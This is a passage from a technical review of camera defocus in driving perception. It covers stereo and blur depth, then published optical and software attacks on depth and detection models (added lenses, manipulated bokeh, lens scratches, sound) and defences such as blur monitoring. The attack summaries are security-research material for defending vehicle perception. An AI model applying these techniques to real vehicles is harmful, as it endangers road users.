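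The cause of the defocus also matters, because moving the sensor changes the magnification, whereas changing the focal length with the sensor in place does not (Schechner and Kiryati, 2000, *Depth from Defocus vs. Stereo*). Schechner and Kiryati describe corrections for magnification as usually insignificant in methods that find distance by focusing. Magnification matters more in stereo, where a shift of one pixel at 20 m already causes a depth error of more than a metre.

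### Why blur adds little to stereo in a car

Blur and disparity are closely related, because a lens is a kind of stereo system. Schechner and Kiryati imagine covering a lens except for two pinholes at opposite ends of its diameter. An out-of-focus point then produces two dots on the sensor, one through each hole. The distance between the dots equals the diameter of the blur disc that the open lens would produce. It also equals the disparity between two pinhole cameras placed at the holes and both aimed at a point at the focus distance.

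The formulas give the same relation. In terms of the aperture diameter A and the lens-to-sensor distance v₀, the earlier blur formula is

c = A·v₀·|1/s − 1/d|

The disparity of an object at distance d is B·v₀/d, and at the focus distance s it is B·v₀/s. The difference between the two is

ΔD = B·v₀·|1/s − 1/d|

so c/ΔD = A/B. Blur and disparity respond to distance in exactly the same way, and only the width of the aperture and the separation of the cameras set their sizes.

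The 6 mm lens at f/1.6 has an aperture of 3.75 mm, and the cameras are 120 mm apart, so the disparity changes 32 times as much as the blur. When an object moves from 20 to 21 m, its disparity changes by 0.8 pixels and its blur disc by less than 0.03 pixels, a change too small for any program to measure reliably in a street scene. Schechner and Kiryati stress that this difference comes from the sizes involved and not from the principle of either method. Lens apertures are typically about a centimetre wide, and stereo separations are ten to a hundred times larger. If the two were equal, blur and disparity would be equally sensitive to depth.

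Blur does allow depth estimates in some places where stereo fails. Two cameras side by side can't locate a horizontal kerb because it looks the same all along an image row, but a blur disc spreads in every direction, so blur can indicate the kerb's distance. Stereo also has nothing to match where a lamp post hides part of the background from one camera. Blur still allows an estimate there because a lens gathers light across its whole opening, and the error is small if the post covers only a little of the view.

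### CodedStereo: more light without losing depth of field

A stereo designer could avoid defocus by narrowing both apertures, but the pictures would be darker and noisier. *CodedStereo* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calculates the loss of light for a 50 mm lens focused at 1 m. A depth of field of 1 m requires f/32, which admits a sixteenth of the light that f/8 does. A longer exposure could make up for the lost light, but it would add motion blur.

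Their solution was a phase mask, a transparent plate whose thickness varies across the aperture. The mask delays some parts of the light wave more than others while blocking almost no light. The lens's PSF still changes with distance, but it preserves more recoverable detail than an ordinary blur disc.

Tan and colleagues first used software to restore each camera's picture separately before matching. This did not help much. The restored pictures looked good, but they differed in tiny details that no viewer would notice, and the matching failed in those places. They therefore optimised the shape of the mask together with two networks, one that estimates disparity directly from the blurred pictures and one that restores the picture. They used about 35,000 simulated stereo pairs for this.

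The design used 50 mm lenses at f/8, 22 mm apart and focused at 1 m, for scenes between 0.7 and 1.7 m away. Without a mask, points at either end of that range would have blur discs nearly 30 pixels wide. In simulation, the mask gave six times the depth of field of the plain f/8 lens, measured in disparity and judged by the quality of the restored picture. The next table compares this mask with three others.

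| Mask | Average disparity error | Pixels wrong by more than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CodedStereo | 1.51 pixels | 7.9% |
| Designed to make blur vary strongly with distance | 1.83 pixels | 10.4% |
| Designed to keep blur similar at all distances | 1.93 pixels | 10.3% |
| Optimised for sharp pictures, each restored separately | 2.05 pixels | 11.7% |

The mask that produced the best restored pictures gave the worst disparity, so anyone who adds deblurring to a stereo system should test the distance estimates as well as the picture quality.

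In a prototype, the mask took 0.6 seconds to produce results close to those of an f/32 lens with a 10-second exposure. But the prototype used a single camera, which a motorised stage moved 22 mm sideways between pictures, so the scenes had to stay still. Both views also came through the same lens and mask, without the focus differences that two separate cameras would have. Any change of focal length, aperture, focus distance or pixel size requires a new mask and new training, so the method suits a fixed close-range system better than a range of car cameras.

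### Methods that combine blur and disparity

In CodedStereo, the aperture is more than a quarter as wide as the separation between the views, compared with one thirty-second in the car example. At close range, and with an aperture this wide relative to the separation, blur can help stereo depth estimation.

*A Learning-based Framework for Hybrid Depth-from-Defocus and Stereo Matching* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2017) tested a network that takes a sharp stereo pair and a third, defocused picture from the left viewpoint. One branch compared the two left pictures for blur, and the other matched the stereo pair. Blur alone gave clean object outlines but noisy flat surfaces, while stereo alone gave smooth surfaces whose depth leaked across outlines. In simulation, combining the two was best on almost every measure if the branches exchanged information before producing their final results. Merging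 only the final results did worse than stereo alone. The experiment doesn't test whether stereo matching is insensitive to defocus, as Chen and colleagues say it is, because the stereo branch received only sharp pictures.

*Blur aware metric depth estimation with multi-focus plenoptic cameras* (Labussière, Teulière and Ait-Aider, 2023) estimates depth from views with unequal blur. The camera has an array of tiny lenses with different focal lengths in front of its sensor, which record many small views of the scene with different amounts of blur. Earlier methods compared only views with the same focus, or discarded the blurred ones. Labussière and colleagues included the expected blur in the model that links each view to distance, and found that this improved the depth estimates. Software can evidently handle unequal blur when the size of the blur is known, but it is not known in a camera that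 has drifted.

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Binocular-Encoding Optics for RGBD Imaging Using Joint Stereo and Focus Cues*, deliberately made the two cameras different by giving them complementary patterned optical elements. A network trained for this pair restores the picture and estimates depth. In tests at distances from 0.67 to 8 m, Liu and colleagues report better depth in fine detail than existing systems and a gain of 2.96 decibels in picture quality.

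A still newer method, presented in Yan and Dansereau's *Differentiable Task-Driven Coded Aperture Camera Design with 3D Gaussian Scene Representations* (2026), optimises the camera design together with the depth network. It adjusts the focal length, f-number, focus distance, sensor, camera separation and a mask of open and closed cells in the aperture. The stereo version sharpens each view, matches the sharpened views and then combines the disparity with the blur. Yan and Dansereau restricted their simulations to close-range scenes, where blur is most informative about distance.

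### A test for a stereo pair

A useful test has to separate the effects of lost texture, mismatched appearance and changed scale. The following conditions do this. Displacements of 5, 10 and 20 µm are reasonable for the example camera.

| Condition | Distant objects | Main effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors in focus | Sharp in both pictures | Normal accuracy |
| Both displaced equally, first back and then forwards | Equal blur, equal scale | Lost texture |
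| Left sensor alone, then right alone, in both directions | Unequal blur, unequal scale | The complete fault |
| One sensor back, the other forwards | Nearly equal blur, opposite changes of scale | Scale error |
| Sharp pair, with software blur in one picture | Unequal blur, equal scale | Mismatched appearance |

Each camera's image needs a separate blur test because most networks calculate the disparity map for the left image. Blur in that image can damage the outlines in the map as well as the matching, so the two tests may give different results.

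The tester should first run the analysis with the calibration from the sharp condition, as a product on the road would, and then repeat it with a fresh calibration at each sensor position. Any error that disappears with the fresh calibration came from the change of scale, and the rest comes from the blur.

A flat, well-textured wall that fills the picture is a good first target, at several distances and not only near 3.6 m. Street scenes with lidar measurements should follow, because walls have no outlines or hidden background. For each distance, the report should give the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than one pixel, the share with no match, and the signed median error. It should give this median separately for the left, centre and right of the picture. If one sensor is displaced, the wall appears too near on one side and too far on the other, and a single median for the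 whole picture could be almost zero.

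## Judging the risk of deliberate defocus

A camera can also lose focus because someone has tampered with it. In the best-known example, LensAttack, Zhou and colleagues put a lens in front of a camera to make a monocular depth model misjudge distances. The lens works mainly by changing the apparent size of objects, and defocus is a side effect. Other researchers have altered blur in software, scratched a lens cover or shaken a camera with sound. Attacks on the camera itself mostly affect one vehicle at a time, whereas ordinary focus drift can affect every vehicle with the same camera design.

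### How an added lens changes the estimated distance

A car twice as far away has an image half as large, and depth models learn to use this relationship. A concave lens shrinks the image of the vehicle ahead, so the model should place it too far away and the car may brake too late. A convex lens enlarges the image, so the model should place the vehicle too near and the car may brake for no reason. Zhou and colleagues calculate the distance they intend the model to report as

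intended distance = true distance × (image size without the lens) / (image size with the lens)

They first tested this idea in software by resizing street pictures without adding blur. The three depth models were Monodepth2, Depth Hints and Lite-Mono. The table lists Monodepth2's distance estimates for a vehicle next to the distance the vehicle's new image size would imply.

| Change to the picture | Estimate before | Estimate after | Implied by size |
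|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture enlarged 1.25 times | 21.1 m | 16.4 m | 16.9 m |
| Whole picture enlarged 1.67 times | 21.1 m | 14.0 m | 12.6 m |
| Area around the vehicle enlarged 2 times | 24.7 m | 17.3 m | 12.3 m |
| Area around the vehicle enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 11.4 m | 8.2 m |
| Area around the vehicle shrunk to 0.8 | 14.0 m | 14.3 m | 17.5 m |
| Area around the vehicle shrunk to 0.6 | 14.0 m | 14.8 m | 23.3 m |

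Enlarging the whole picture changed the distance estimate about as much as the geometry predicts. Shrinking only the area around the vehicle changed it by less than a metre, probably because the surrounding road still indicated the original distance. The other two models' estimates changed in the same directions. A concave lens that covers only part of the view is therefore a weak attack, even without the complication of blur.

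### What the physical trials measured

For the physical trials, Zhou and colleagues used a camera on the roof of a test car and an iPhone 12 Pro Max. They photographed a vehicle at 6, 9 and 12 m through lenses of several strengths, with 63 trials for each type of lens. All the estimated distances in metres came from Monodepth2, so these trials don't show how the other two models would respond to a real lens.

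The attack's score is the difference between the measured distance and the distance the attacker intended, divided by the intended distance. A low score means that the attacker controls the estimate well, so it doesn't show that the attack is harmless.

| Camera | Concave lenses | Convex lenses, vehicle detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car camera | 13.9% | 19.3% |
| Phone | 9.1% | 40.4% |
| Average | 11.48% | 29.84% |

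The concave result is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because many of the lenses should have changed the distance only slightly. Even without a lens, the estimates were wrong by 2.8% to 14.9%. If the lenses had not changed the estimates at all, the estimates would have missed the intended distances by 12.7% on average, hardly more than the 11.48% that Zhou and colleagues report. On the car camera at 6 m, eight of the nine concave trials gave a nearer estimate than the trial with no lens, although a concave lens should make the vehicle seem farther away.

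The phone trials at 12 m give the best evidence that the attack can work. With the concave lenses, the estimates came within 4.1% of the intended distance on average, while unchanged estimates would have missed it by 9.9%. In one trial the estimate was 16.7 m, compared with 12.7 m without the lens. A driving system that used this estimate would calculate that it had four extra metres in which to stop.

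Some of the intended distances are doubtful. With one concave lens 2 cm from the phone, the calculation gives 5.82 m for a vehicle at 6 m, when the result should be more than 6 m. The likely cause is that Zhou and colleagues entered 26 mm as the phone's focal length. This is a 35 mm-film equivalent, which describes the phone's field of view, and the lens's real focal length is about 5 mm. With 5 mm, the intended distance becomes about 6.4 m, and the error in that trial falls from 22% to 10%.

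The convex average leaves out every trial in which the object detector, YOLOv8, failed to find the vehicle. According to the full results in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, the first version of the study, this excluded ten of the 63 trials. Including them would raise the average from 29.84% to about 69%. Part of that increase comes from how the error is calculated. If an attacker intends a vehicle at 6 m to appear at 2 m and the model still reports 6 m, the error is 200%, even though the attack has not changed the reported distance.

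Strong blur therefore made the attack less precise, but it could also hide the vehicle from the detector. An attacker who wants a particular false distance would count a missed vehicle as a failure, but for the people in the car it may be more dangerous than a distance error of a few metres.

### Separating the size change from the blur

A real lens changes the size and blur of an image together, and the physical trials never varied one without the other. Some results suggest that size was not the only influence. Without a lens, the phone estimated the distance to a vehicle 12 m away as 12.7 m. One convex lens was meant to lower the estimate to 10.5 m, but the estimate rose to 14.9 m. Enlarging the image should have lowered it. Blur may have raised it, as it would in a model that treats blurred objects as distant, but a single photograph can't establish this.

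A phone's autofocus can compensate for a concave lens more easily than a convex one. Light that has passed through a concave lens spreads as if it came from an object a few tens of centimetres away, and a phone can focus at that distance. Light from a convex lens is already converging when it reaches the camera, and autofocus normally has no setting for this because no ordinary object sends out converging light. This could explain why the phone gave the most accurate results with concave lenses and the least accurate with convex ones. A fixed-focus car camera can't adjust its focus, so phone results are a poor guide to its performance.

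Zhou and colleagues did include blur in a later simulation, which searched for the lens setting that would best control the depth estimate. They replaced each pixel with the average of a square around it and numbered the settings from 1 to 9, with the most blur at 9. These numbers don't correspond to focal lengths of real lenses, and they run the opposite way, since a longer focal length in an added lens gives less blur. The square is also the same size for near and distant objects.

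Choosing the best setting instead of a random one reduced the average error by 6.26 percentage points when the aim was a specific distance. When the aim was to distort the depth as much as possible, it increased the distortion by 11.58 points. Nearly all of the second gain came from convex lenses, for which the strongest setting was always best. But that setting also had the most blur and the largest change in size, so it is unclear from the search which of the two caused the distortion.

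A clearer experiment would test each picture in three forms: resized without blur, blurred without resizing, and resized and blurred. The blur should be calculated from the lens formula and the true distances. Comparing the resized pictures with and without blur would show what defocus adds to the attack.

### Which distance makes the blur stronger

According to Zhou and colleagues, blur is strongest when the added lens is farther from the camera and has a shorter focal length. The first version of their study referred to the object's distance instead, and anyone who quotes that uncorrected sentence could conclude that distant objects blur more in general.

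The earlier calculations support the corrected wording for convex lenses, but a concave lens causes less blur as the gap between it and the camera grows. The statement about focal length applies to the added lens, not the camera's own lens.

### The simulated crash

Zhou and colleagues showed the consequences in the CARLA driving simulator by having a car approach a stationary fire truck. The car stopped behind the truck when its depth estimates were correct, but it braked too late and hit the truck when they were false.

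CARLA supplies a perfect depth map, and in this test the researchers changed its values in the area the imaginary lens covered, so no depth model estimated the false distance. The crash therefore confirms that a car brakes too late when its software receives a distance that is much too long. No one has tested whether a real lens would produce such an error for long enough as the car approaches and the view changes.

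The researchers also put a lens on one of three front cameras and stitched the pictures together. The false depth remained in the combined picture, so stitching alone does not protect against it. They did not test a system that compares overlapping views and rejects one that does not match.

### Whether radar would correct the error

Zhou and colleagues named sensor fusion, which combines the camera with radar or lidar, as one of the most effective defences. A follow-up from the same research group, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that. The researchers tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a driving dataset, applying a simulated LensAttack and several kinds of ordinary blur to the pictures and leaving the radar data intact. The table shows four of the models at the strongest settings.

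| Model | Score | Clean | Simulated lens | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection, mAP | 36.3 | 27.0 | 27.2 |
| CRN | Detection, mAP | 47.3 | 36.6 | 35.3 |
| Cam&mmWave | Mean depth error | 2.04 m | 7.74 m | 10.53 m |
| DORN | Mean depth error | 2.38 m | 4.20 m | 4.68 m |

Large errors occurred even with correct radar data, because these models rely mostly on the camera and use the sparse radar points as a supplement. Removing 70% of the radar points raised the depth error of Cam&mmWave only from 2.04 to 2.09 m. Some detectors also discard radar points that don't match an object already found in the picture, so in those detectors radar can't restore an object that blur has hidden.

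The detection scores probably understate the damage because the researchers altered only the front camera's pictures, while nuScenes has six cameras around the car. Under nearly every kind of strong blur, RADIANT's score settled at about 27, which suggests that the front camera was contributing almost nothing and the remaining detections came from the other five.

Gaussian blur did about as much harm as the simulated lens, so an attacker wouldn't need to change the size of objects to disrupt these models. The warning therefore also applies to accidental defocus. But the blur in these tests was extreme, with filters up to 75 pixels wide, and the lens settings again had no clear link to real focal lengths. A manufacturer should test its own fusion software with realistic blur before relying on radar to compensate for a defocused camera.

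### Adversarial bokeh

An attacker with access to the picture file can add defocus blur in software. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, trained a network to add photographic background blur to a sharp picture, guided by a depth map. They then made tiny changes to the depth map, chosen to mislead an image classifier. The result looks like an ordinary photograph with a soft background.

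On 1,000 pictures, ordinary background blur lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by about 7 percentage points on average. Manipulated blur reduced the accuracy of all four to below 10%. ResNet-50's accuracy was 92.3% on sharp pictures, 86.4% with ordinary blur and 4.6% under the basic attack.

These figures are weak evidence about cameras. A lens blurs each object according to its real distance, so it can't reproduce the blur from a depth map altered pixel by pixel. In the basic attack, the depth values changed by at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would hardly affect a real blur disc. The attack probably exploits the rendering network's sensitivity to its input as much as the classifier's sensitivity to blur.

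The attack also depends on knowing the classifier. Huang and colleagues tested pictures designed to fool ResNet-50 on the other three networks, which still classified 67% to 77% correctly, about 11 or 12 percentage points less than with ordinary blur. Someone who can alter pictures inside a car's computer has easier ways to cause harm than changing the background blur.

### Other attacks on the optics

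Several studies have altered the optics without relying on defocus. Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*, made a classifier fail by placing an electronic light modulator inside a camera system, and found that its effects differed from those of defocus and astigmatism. *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes a simulated lens that causes errors only when a certain printed patch is in view, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal it. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, fooled classifiers by zooming in on objects, which again shows that changing an object's size in the image can be enough to cause errors.

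A more recent attack uses damage to the lens cover. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, calculated where a small scratch would spread light from headlights and bright reflections into streaks. On nuScenes images, the simulated streaks made depth models place vehicles up to 32% too near or 36% too far. Trials with real scratched covers also produced substantial errors. The scene stays in focus, but the scratch is so close to the lens that it is heavily defocused, and the width of its blur disc determines the length of the streak.

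Sound can move parts inside a camera. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to mislead the motion sensors of an image stabiliser, which caused motion blur without touching the camera. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tried lower-pitched sound on a webcam that has no stabiliser. In two frequency bands, the share of YOLO11's detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%.

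They suspect the webcam's autofocus lens, which is light and free to slide, but they didn't measure its movement. The webcam was also fixed rigidly to the loudspeaker, so vibration reached it directly, and the test doesn't show how sound travelling through the air could affect the camera. Fixed-focus car cameras have no such sliding lens. The new autofocus cameras for cars have moving parts, so their makers should include vibration at a range of frequencies in their focus tests.

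### Comparison with ordinary focus drift

The table compares the causes by the access they require and the number of vehicles they could affect.

| Cause | Access needed | Visibility | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary focus drift | None | Nothing to see on the outside | Potentially all with the same camera design |
| Added lens | Physical access to the camera | Noticeable in the prototype | One per lens |
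| Scratched cover | Physical access to the camera | Looks like ordinary wear | One per scratched camera |
| Sound, as in the webcam test | Contact with the camera | Loudspeaker attached to the camera | One at a time |
| Adversarial bokeh | The picture file and knowledge of the model | Looks like a normal photograph | Any system that receives the picture |

An added lens can produce far more blur than drift does. For the 6 mm example camera and an object at 6 m, a convex lens with a 0.2 m focal length placed close to the camera causes the same focus error as moving the sensor about 170 µm. That is more than three times the largest displacement Pandey and colleagues tested. LensAttack's error figures therefore can't be used to estimate the effects of drift, and a camera that passes a drift test may still fail behind an added lens.

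The size of the blur also makes the attack easier to discover. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blur detection could expose it. A lens placed in front of a camera also changes the image suddenly, and the driver or a mechanic can find the lens and remove it. Focus drift develops slowly and leaves no such object to find. He and colleagues point out that an attack on the camera affects only one vehicle, while a misleading object beside the road affects every car that passes. Drift can affect more vehicles than either, because heat and ageing act on every camera of the same design.

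The argument for taking LensAttack seriously is that software may accept a picture taken through the attacker's lens. An attacker who can reach the camera could also cover it, but that would be an obvious fault. The attack is therefore mainly a concern for vehicles that depend on one camera to judge distance and stand unattended in public places. For most manufacturers, focus drift deserves more testing than the attack, since it needs no attacker and could reduce detection in thousands of cars at once.

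## Detecting defocus in use and reducing its effect

Engineers can address defocus in the optics, in the training of the vision model, in software that sharpens the image, in a monitor that detects the fault, and in how the vehicle responds. The optics come first because detail that the lens never captures is hard to replace later. But no lens stays perfect for the life of a car, so the system also needs a way to detect loss of focus.

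### Optical remedies

The simplest optical remedy is a narrower aperture. Doubling the f-number halves the diameter of every blur disc, but it also reduces the aperture's area, and therefore the light, to a quarter. For the 6 mm example camera with its sensor 20 µm out of place, going from f/1.6 to f/3.2 cuts the blur of distant objects from six pixels to three. To keep the picture equally bright, a 10 ms exposure would have to increase to 40 ms, which would smear the cyclist crossing 20 m away over 28 pixels instead of seven. Amplifying the signal fourfold instead avoids the extra smear but also amplifies the noise.

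A narrower aperture reduces defocus blur but admits less light. *Defocus Deblurring Using Dual-Pixel Data* (Abuolaim and Brown, 2020) gives self-driving cars as an example of this conflict, because their cameras have a fixed exposure time and need a wide aperture to admit enough light. A narrower aperture suits a robot in a well-lit warehouse better than a car at night.

Temperature-compensated lenses remove one cause of defocus without any loss of light. Sahin starts from a chart of glasses. One axis shows how strongly each glass separates colours, and the other shows

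ψ = (∂n/∂T)/(n − 1) − α

where n is the refractive index, T the temperature and α the rate at which the glass expands. ψ is the relative change in a lens's focusing power per degree. To match the expansion of an aluminium barrel, Sahin draws a straight line that meets the ψ axis at −24 parts per million per degree. Two glasses on that line can form a lens whose focal length grows as fast as the barrel does, and which also brings red and blue light to the same focus. Software then refines this starting pair into a five-element design. The f/1.6 version needed two aspherical surfaces, and in simulation it kept at least 60% contrast at 111 line pairs per millimetre from −40 °C to 100 °C.

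The compensation works only for changes that reverse when the temperature does. Pandey and colleagues also name ageing as a cause of defocus, and the choice of glass cannot correct permanent changes such as creep in a solder joint.

Autofocus can correct both, because an actuator moves the lens or the sensor whatever the cause of the error. The camera must work out which way to move it. Many cameras use a dual-pixel sensor, which has two light detectors at each pixel, one for each half of the lens. Light from a point in focus reaches both detectors of the same pixel, while light from an out-of-focus point forms two slightly shifted images. The size of the shift gives the amount of defocus, and its direction shows whether the focus is too near or too far.

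Refocusing doesn't increase the depth of field, so a long-lens camera that focuses on a pedestrian at 5 m still blurs the road ahead. The camera could also focus on a raindrop on the windscreen, but a car maker can reduce that risk by limiting the actuator's travel to the few micrometres needed to correct drift. In a stereo pair, even a small adjustment can change the scale of one image, so the calibration has to account for it. Phase masks extend the depth of field without moving parts, but they need software designed for the specific mask.

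### Training with blurred pictures

A vision model can learn to use the detail that remains in blurred images. Müller and colleagues developed OpticsAugment, a training method that blurs images with OpticsBench kernels. They report an average gain of 18% on OpticsBench and 5.3 percentage points on the ImageNet-C corruptions, both on ImageNet-100, the 100-category version of ImageNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five networks, averaged over all OpticsBench corruptions and severities.

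| Network | Ordinary training | OpticsAugment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 28.4 | 50.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 32.6 | 52.3 |
| ResNet101 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| EfficientNet | 32.3 | 42.4 |
| MobileNet | 28.9 | 39.0 |

These five gains average 15.4 percentage points, so the 18% must come from a different selection or a different way of averaging. The two smallest networks gained the least, which is a drawback for cars and drones with limited computing power. The gain also depended on blur severity. For ResNeXt50, it rose from 17 points at the mildest severity to 30 at the middle one, then fell to 15 at the strongest, where little usable detail remains.

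The benefit only partly carries over to unfamiliar blur. The plain disc, which was not among the training kernels, showed the smallest gain at every severity. The earlier detector experiment showed the same pattern. Results also improved for other kinds of image damage, including fog, frost and pixelation, but not for JPEG compression or low contrast. Adding AugMix, a general method that mixes altered copies of each training picture, further improved results on common corruptions but reduced accuracy on OpticsBench.

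Training with OpticsAugment can reduce accuracy on sharp pictures, but the size of the loss is uncertain. On the full ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 1.9 points (from 76.1% to 74.2%) in one comparison and by 5.5 points (from 76.9% to 71.4%) in another table of the same study. The ordinary network's accuracy on blurred pictures also differs between the two, at 33.2% and 41.0%, so they probably used different versions of the network or prepared the pictures differently. The object detector described earlier lost almost no accuracy on sharp pictures. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore measure the loss on sharp pictures from the actual camera, because most cameras will be in focus most of the time.

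A general method can also outperform specialised blur. In the second table, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, another general method, scored 49.3% on OpticsBench, compared with 45.2% for OpticsAugment. DeepAugment did worse only on some kinds of blur, notably coma. Müller and colleagues used a short, simple training schedule, so a longer one might narrow the gap.

It makes sense for a car maker to train on blur measured from several production cameras, with the sensor displaced in both directions. It also makes sense to reserve at least one real defocused camera for the final test, which the SOLAS retraining did not do.

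### Sharpening the picture afterwards

Deblurring software tries to undo the blur before the image reaches the vision model. The lens multiplies the scene's contrast at each level of detail by the MTF, so the software has to divide by the same number. If 20% of the contrast remains at a given level of detail, the software must multiply the signal there by five, which also multiplies the sensor's noise by five.

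Division is impossible where the MTF is zero. A blur disc six pixels wide removes all contrast from stripes that repeat every 4.9 or 2.7 pixels. Strong stripes, weak stripes and a plain grey surface then produce the same picture, so the picture alone can't be used to determine which was in the scene. Stripes with spacings between those two survive faintly, with bright and dark reversed. Software can correct the reversal if the disc's size is known and noise hasn't hidden the stripes.

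A neural network can use what it learned in training to fill in detail lost to defocus. It may complete the regular bars of a zebra crossing correctly, but it is inferring them, and a convincing edge in its output may not exist in the scene. A second picture with different blur can supply real information about the missing detail, because its blur removes different spatial frequencies.

Dual-pixel sensors provide two such views in one exposure. Each view comes through half the lens, so its blur is narrower than in the combined picture. Abuolaim and Brown were early to use these sensors for deblurring. In 2020 they photographed 500 static scenes at f/4 and f/22 and trained a network to turn the blurred f/4 pictures into the sharp f/22 ones. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the average pixel error falls, was 25.13 decibels with both views and 24.34 with a single picture, compared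 with 23.84 for the best older method. The second view therefore reduced the mean squared error by roughly 17%.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. More recent systems, such as the 2025 binocular camera by Liu, Ou and colleagues and the 2026 design method by Yan and Dansereau, optimise the optics together with the image-processing software, which gives designers some control over which details the lens preserves. This does not help a car already on the road with an ordinary lens, and a restoration network trained for one lens may fail when the focus drifts.

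As in the CodedStereo experiment, better-looking pictures don't guarantee better perception. A deblurring step should stay in the product only if it raises recall or depth accuracy on real defocused pictures without causing new errors on sharp ones.

### Measuring blur in one picture

Many programs test for blur with the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

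Laplacian = above + below + left + right − 4 × centre

Suppose every row of a patch with five rows and six columns has the pixel values 10, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100. The patch contains a sharp vertical edge between dark and light.

1. The third pixel of an inner row has the value 10. Its neighbours above, below and to the left are also 10, and the one on the right is 100. The Laplacian is 130 − 40 = 90.
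2. The same calculation for the four inner pixels of the row gives 0, 90, −90 and 0.
3. The average of these is zero, so the variance is the average of their squares: (0 + 8,100 + 8,100 + 0)/4 = 4,050.

If blur replaces each value with the average of three neighbouring pixels, the row becomes 10, 10, 40, 70, 100, 100 and the variance falls to 450. A program that reports blur whenever the variance is below, say, 1,000 would detect this blur, but the next table shows why that rule would give wrong results.

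| Patch | Every row | Laplacian of inner pixels | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 10, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 90, −90, 0 | 4,050 |
| Defocused edge | 10, 10, 40, 70, 100, 100 | 30, 0, 0, −30 | 450 |
| Sharp edge in fog | 40, 40, 40, 70, 70, 70 | 0, 30, −30, 0 | 450 |
| Bare wall in focus | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Fog that cuts the contrast to a third gives the same score as the defocused edge, and a bare wall scores even lower. Noise raises the score. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ adds about 20σ² to the variance, so a standard deviation of five grey levels adds 500. A defocused camera that produces noisy pictures at night could therefore pass the test.

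HiFST, a frequency-based method, maps the sharp and blurred areas of an image. It calculates how quickly brightness changes at each pixel, splits the result into coarse and fine patterns at several resolutions, and combines the finest ones into the map. Local binary patterns record which neighbours are brighter than the central pixel. Some of these patterns are much rarer in blurred patches than in sharp ones, so counting them also gives a sharpness map. *Seeing Through the Blur* (2025) describes other methods that estimate the amount of defocus at every pixel, from edges, from regions or with a neural network.

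Zhou and colleagues suggest blur detection as a defence against LensAttack, and show the output of the Laplacian, HiFST and local-pattern methods on one picture taken through a convex lens. The blurred area stands out in the results, but one picture cannot show how many attacks the methods would miss or how often they would stop a car that had no fault. The example was also fairly easy because the lens covered only part of the view and left a sharp background for comparison, whereas a camera that has drifted out of focus may have no sharp area at all.

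### Blur measurements for car cameras

*ARDÁN*, the tool that measured sharpness in the segmentation tests, selects valid slanted edges in ordinary driving scenes, calculates the MTF50 of each, and reports the results for three rings around the image centre and for an eight-by-five grid. On five public driving datasets, lenses with little distortion gave fairly constant values of 0.18 to 0.25 cycles per pixel, while values for lenses with strong distortion ranged from 0.12 to 0.4. Correcting the distortion artificially raised the readings, so a monitor has to use the uncorrected images.

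This approach avoids the fog error in the table. The slanted-edge calculation scales each edge by its own contrast, so the sharp edge gives the same MTF in fog as in clear air. The result is also in the same units as the factory's sharpness limit. Good edges are hard to find, however. The border of a shadow is soft even in perfect focus. Part of the car's own body may also be in view, so *Measuring Natural Scenes SFR of Automotive Fisheye Cameras* (2024) masks out the vehicle before it searches for edges.

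Traffic signs reduce the uncertainty because their shape is known. *Quantitative Kernel Estimation from Traffic Signs using Slanted Edge Spatial Frequency Response* describes a method that blurs a sharp reference sign with many candidate PSFs and keeps the PSF that best reproduces the edges in the photographed sign. The candidates come from a model built on about 1,300 simulated PSFs. When the true PSF was known, its correlation with the estimate was between 0.84 and 0.99. The method uses regions 45 pixels square, and with the 6 mm example camera a sign 0.75 m wide shrinks to that size at about 48 m, so the method would measure sharpness only on fairly near signs.

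A monitor can also use a neural network that needs no special target. In *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Wischow, Gallego and colleagues trained one to estimate the MTF from small patches of ordinary scenes. Its average error was 0.3 to 5.3 percentage points of contrast for blur discs 3 to 21 pixels wide.

Noise can ruin these estimates. When Wischow and colleagues added sensor noise of ten grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, the error for an 11-pixel disc rose from 0.6 to 60.4 points. The network treated the noise as fine detail and greatly overestimated the picture's sharpness. They therefore recommend measuring noise first. If it is high, their program adds a known blur to suppress it, estimates the total blur, and divides out the part that it added.

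Wischow and colleagues measure in advance how blur and noise affect an object detector's performance. Their framework then uses these measurements to adjust the camera's settings and improve detection. On a robot in a dim car park, it shortened the exposure to reduce motion blur and raised the gain to compensate. The detector's average precision for cars rose from 47.5% to 60.6%, compared with 26.1% under the camera's built-in exposure control. The robot did not correct defocus. Wischow and colleagues mention that the framework could also drive a focus motor, but they didn't test one.

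It is important to measure how defocus affects detection, because more blur doesn't always mean more risk. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) trained a network to recognise 12 kinds of image damage and combine their severities into a health score between 0 and 1. For defocus alone, the score is (1 − severity) raised to the power 1.54, so a severity of 0.3 gives 0.58, which counts as critical. In tests on simulated damage, the score gave early warning of several problems, including fog and snow. But defocus never reduced the object detector's mAP by the 20% that Aher defined as failure, and mAP tended to rise as the health score fell, with a correlation of −0.91.

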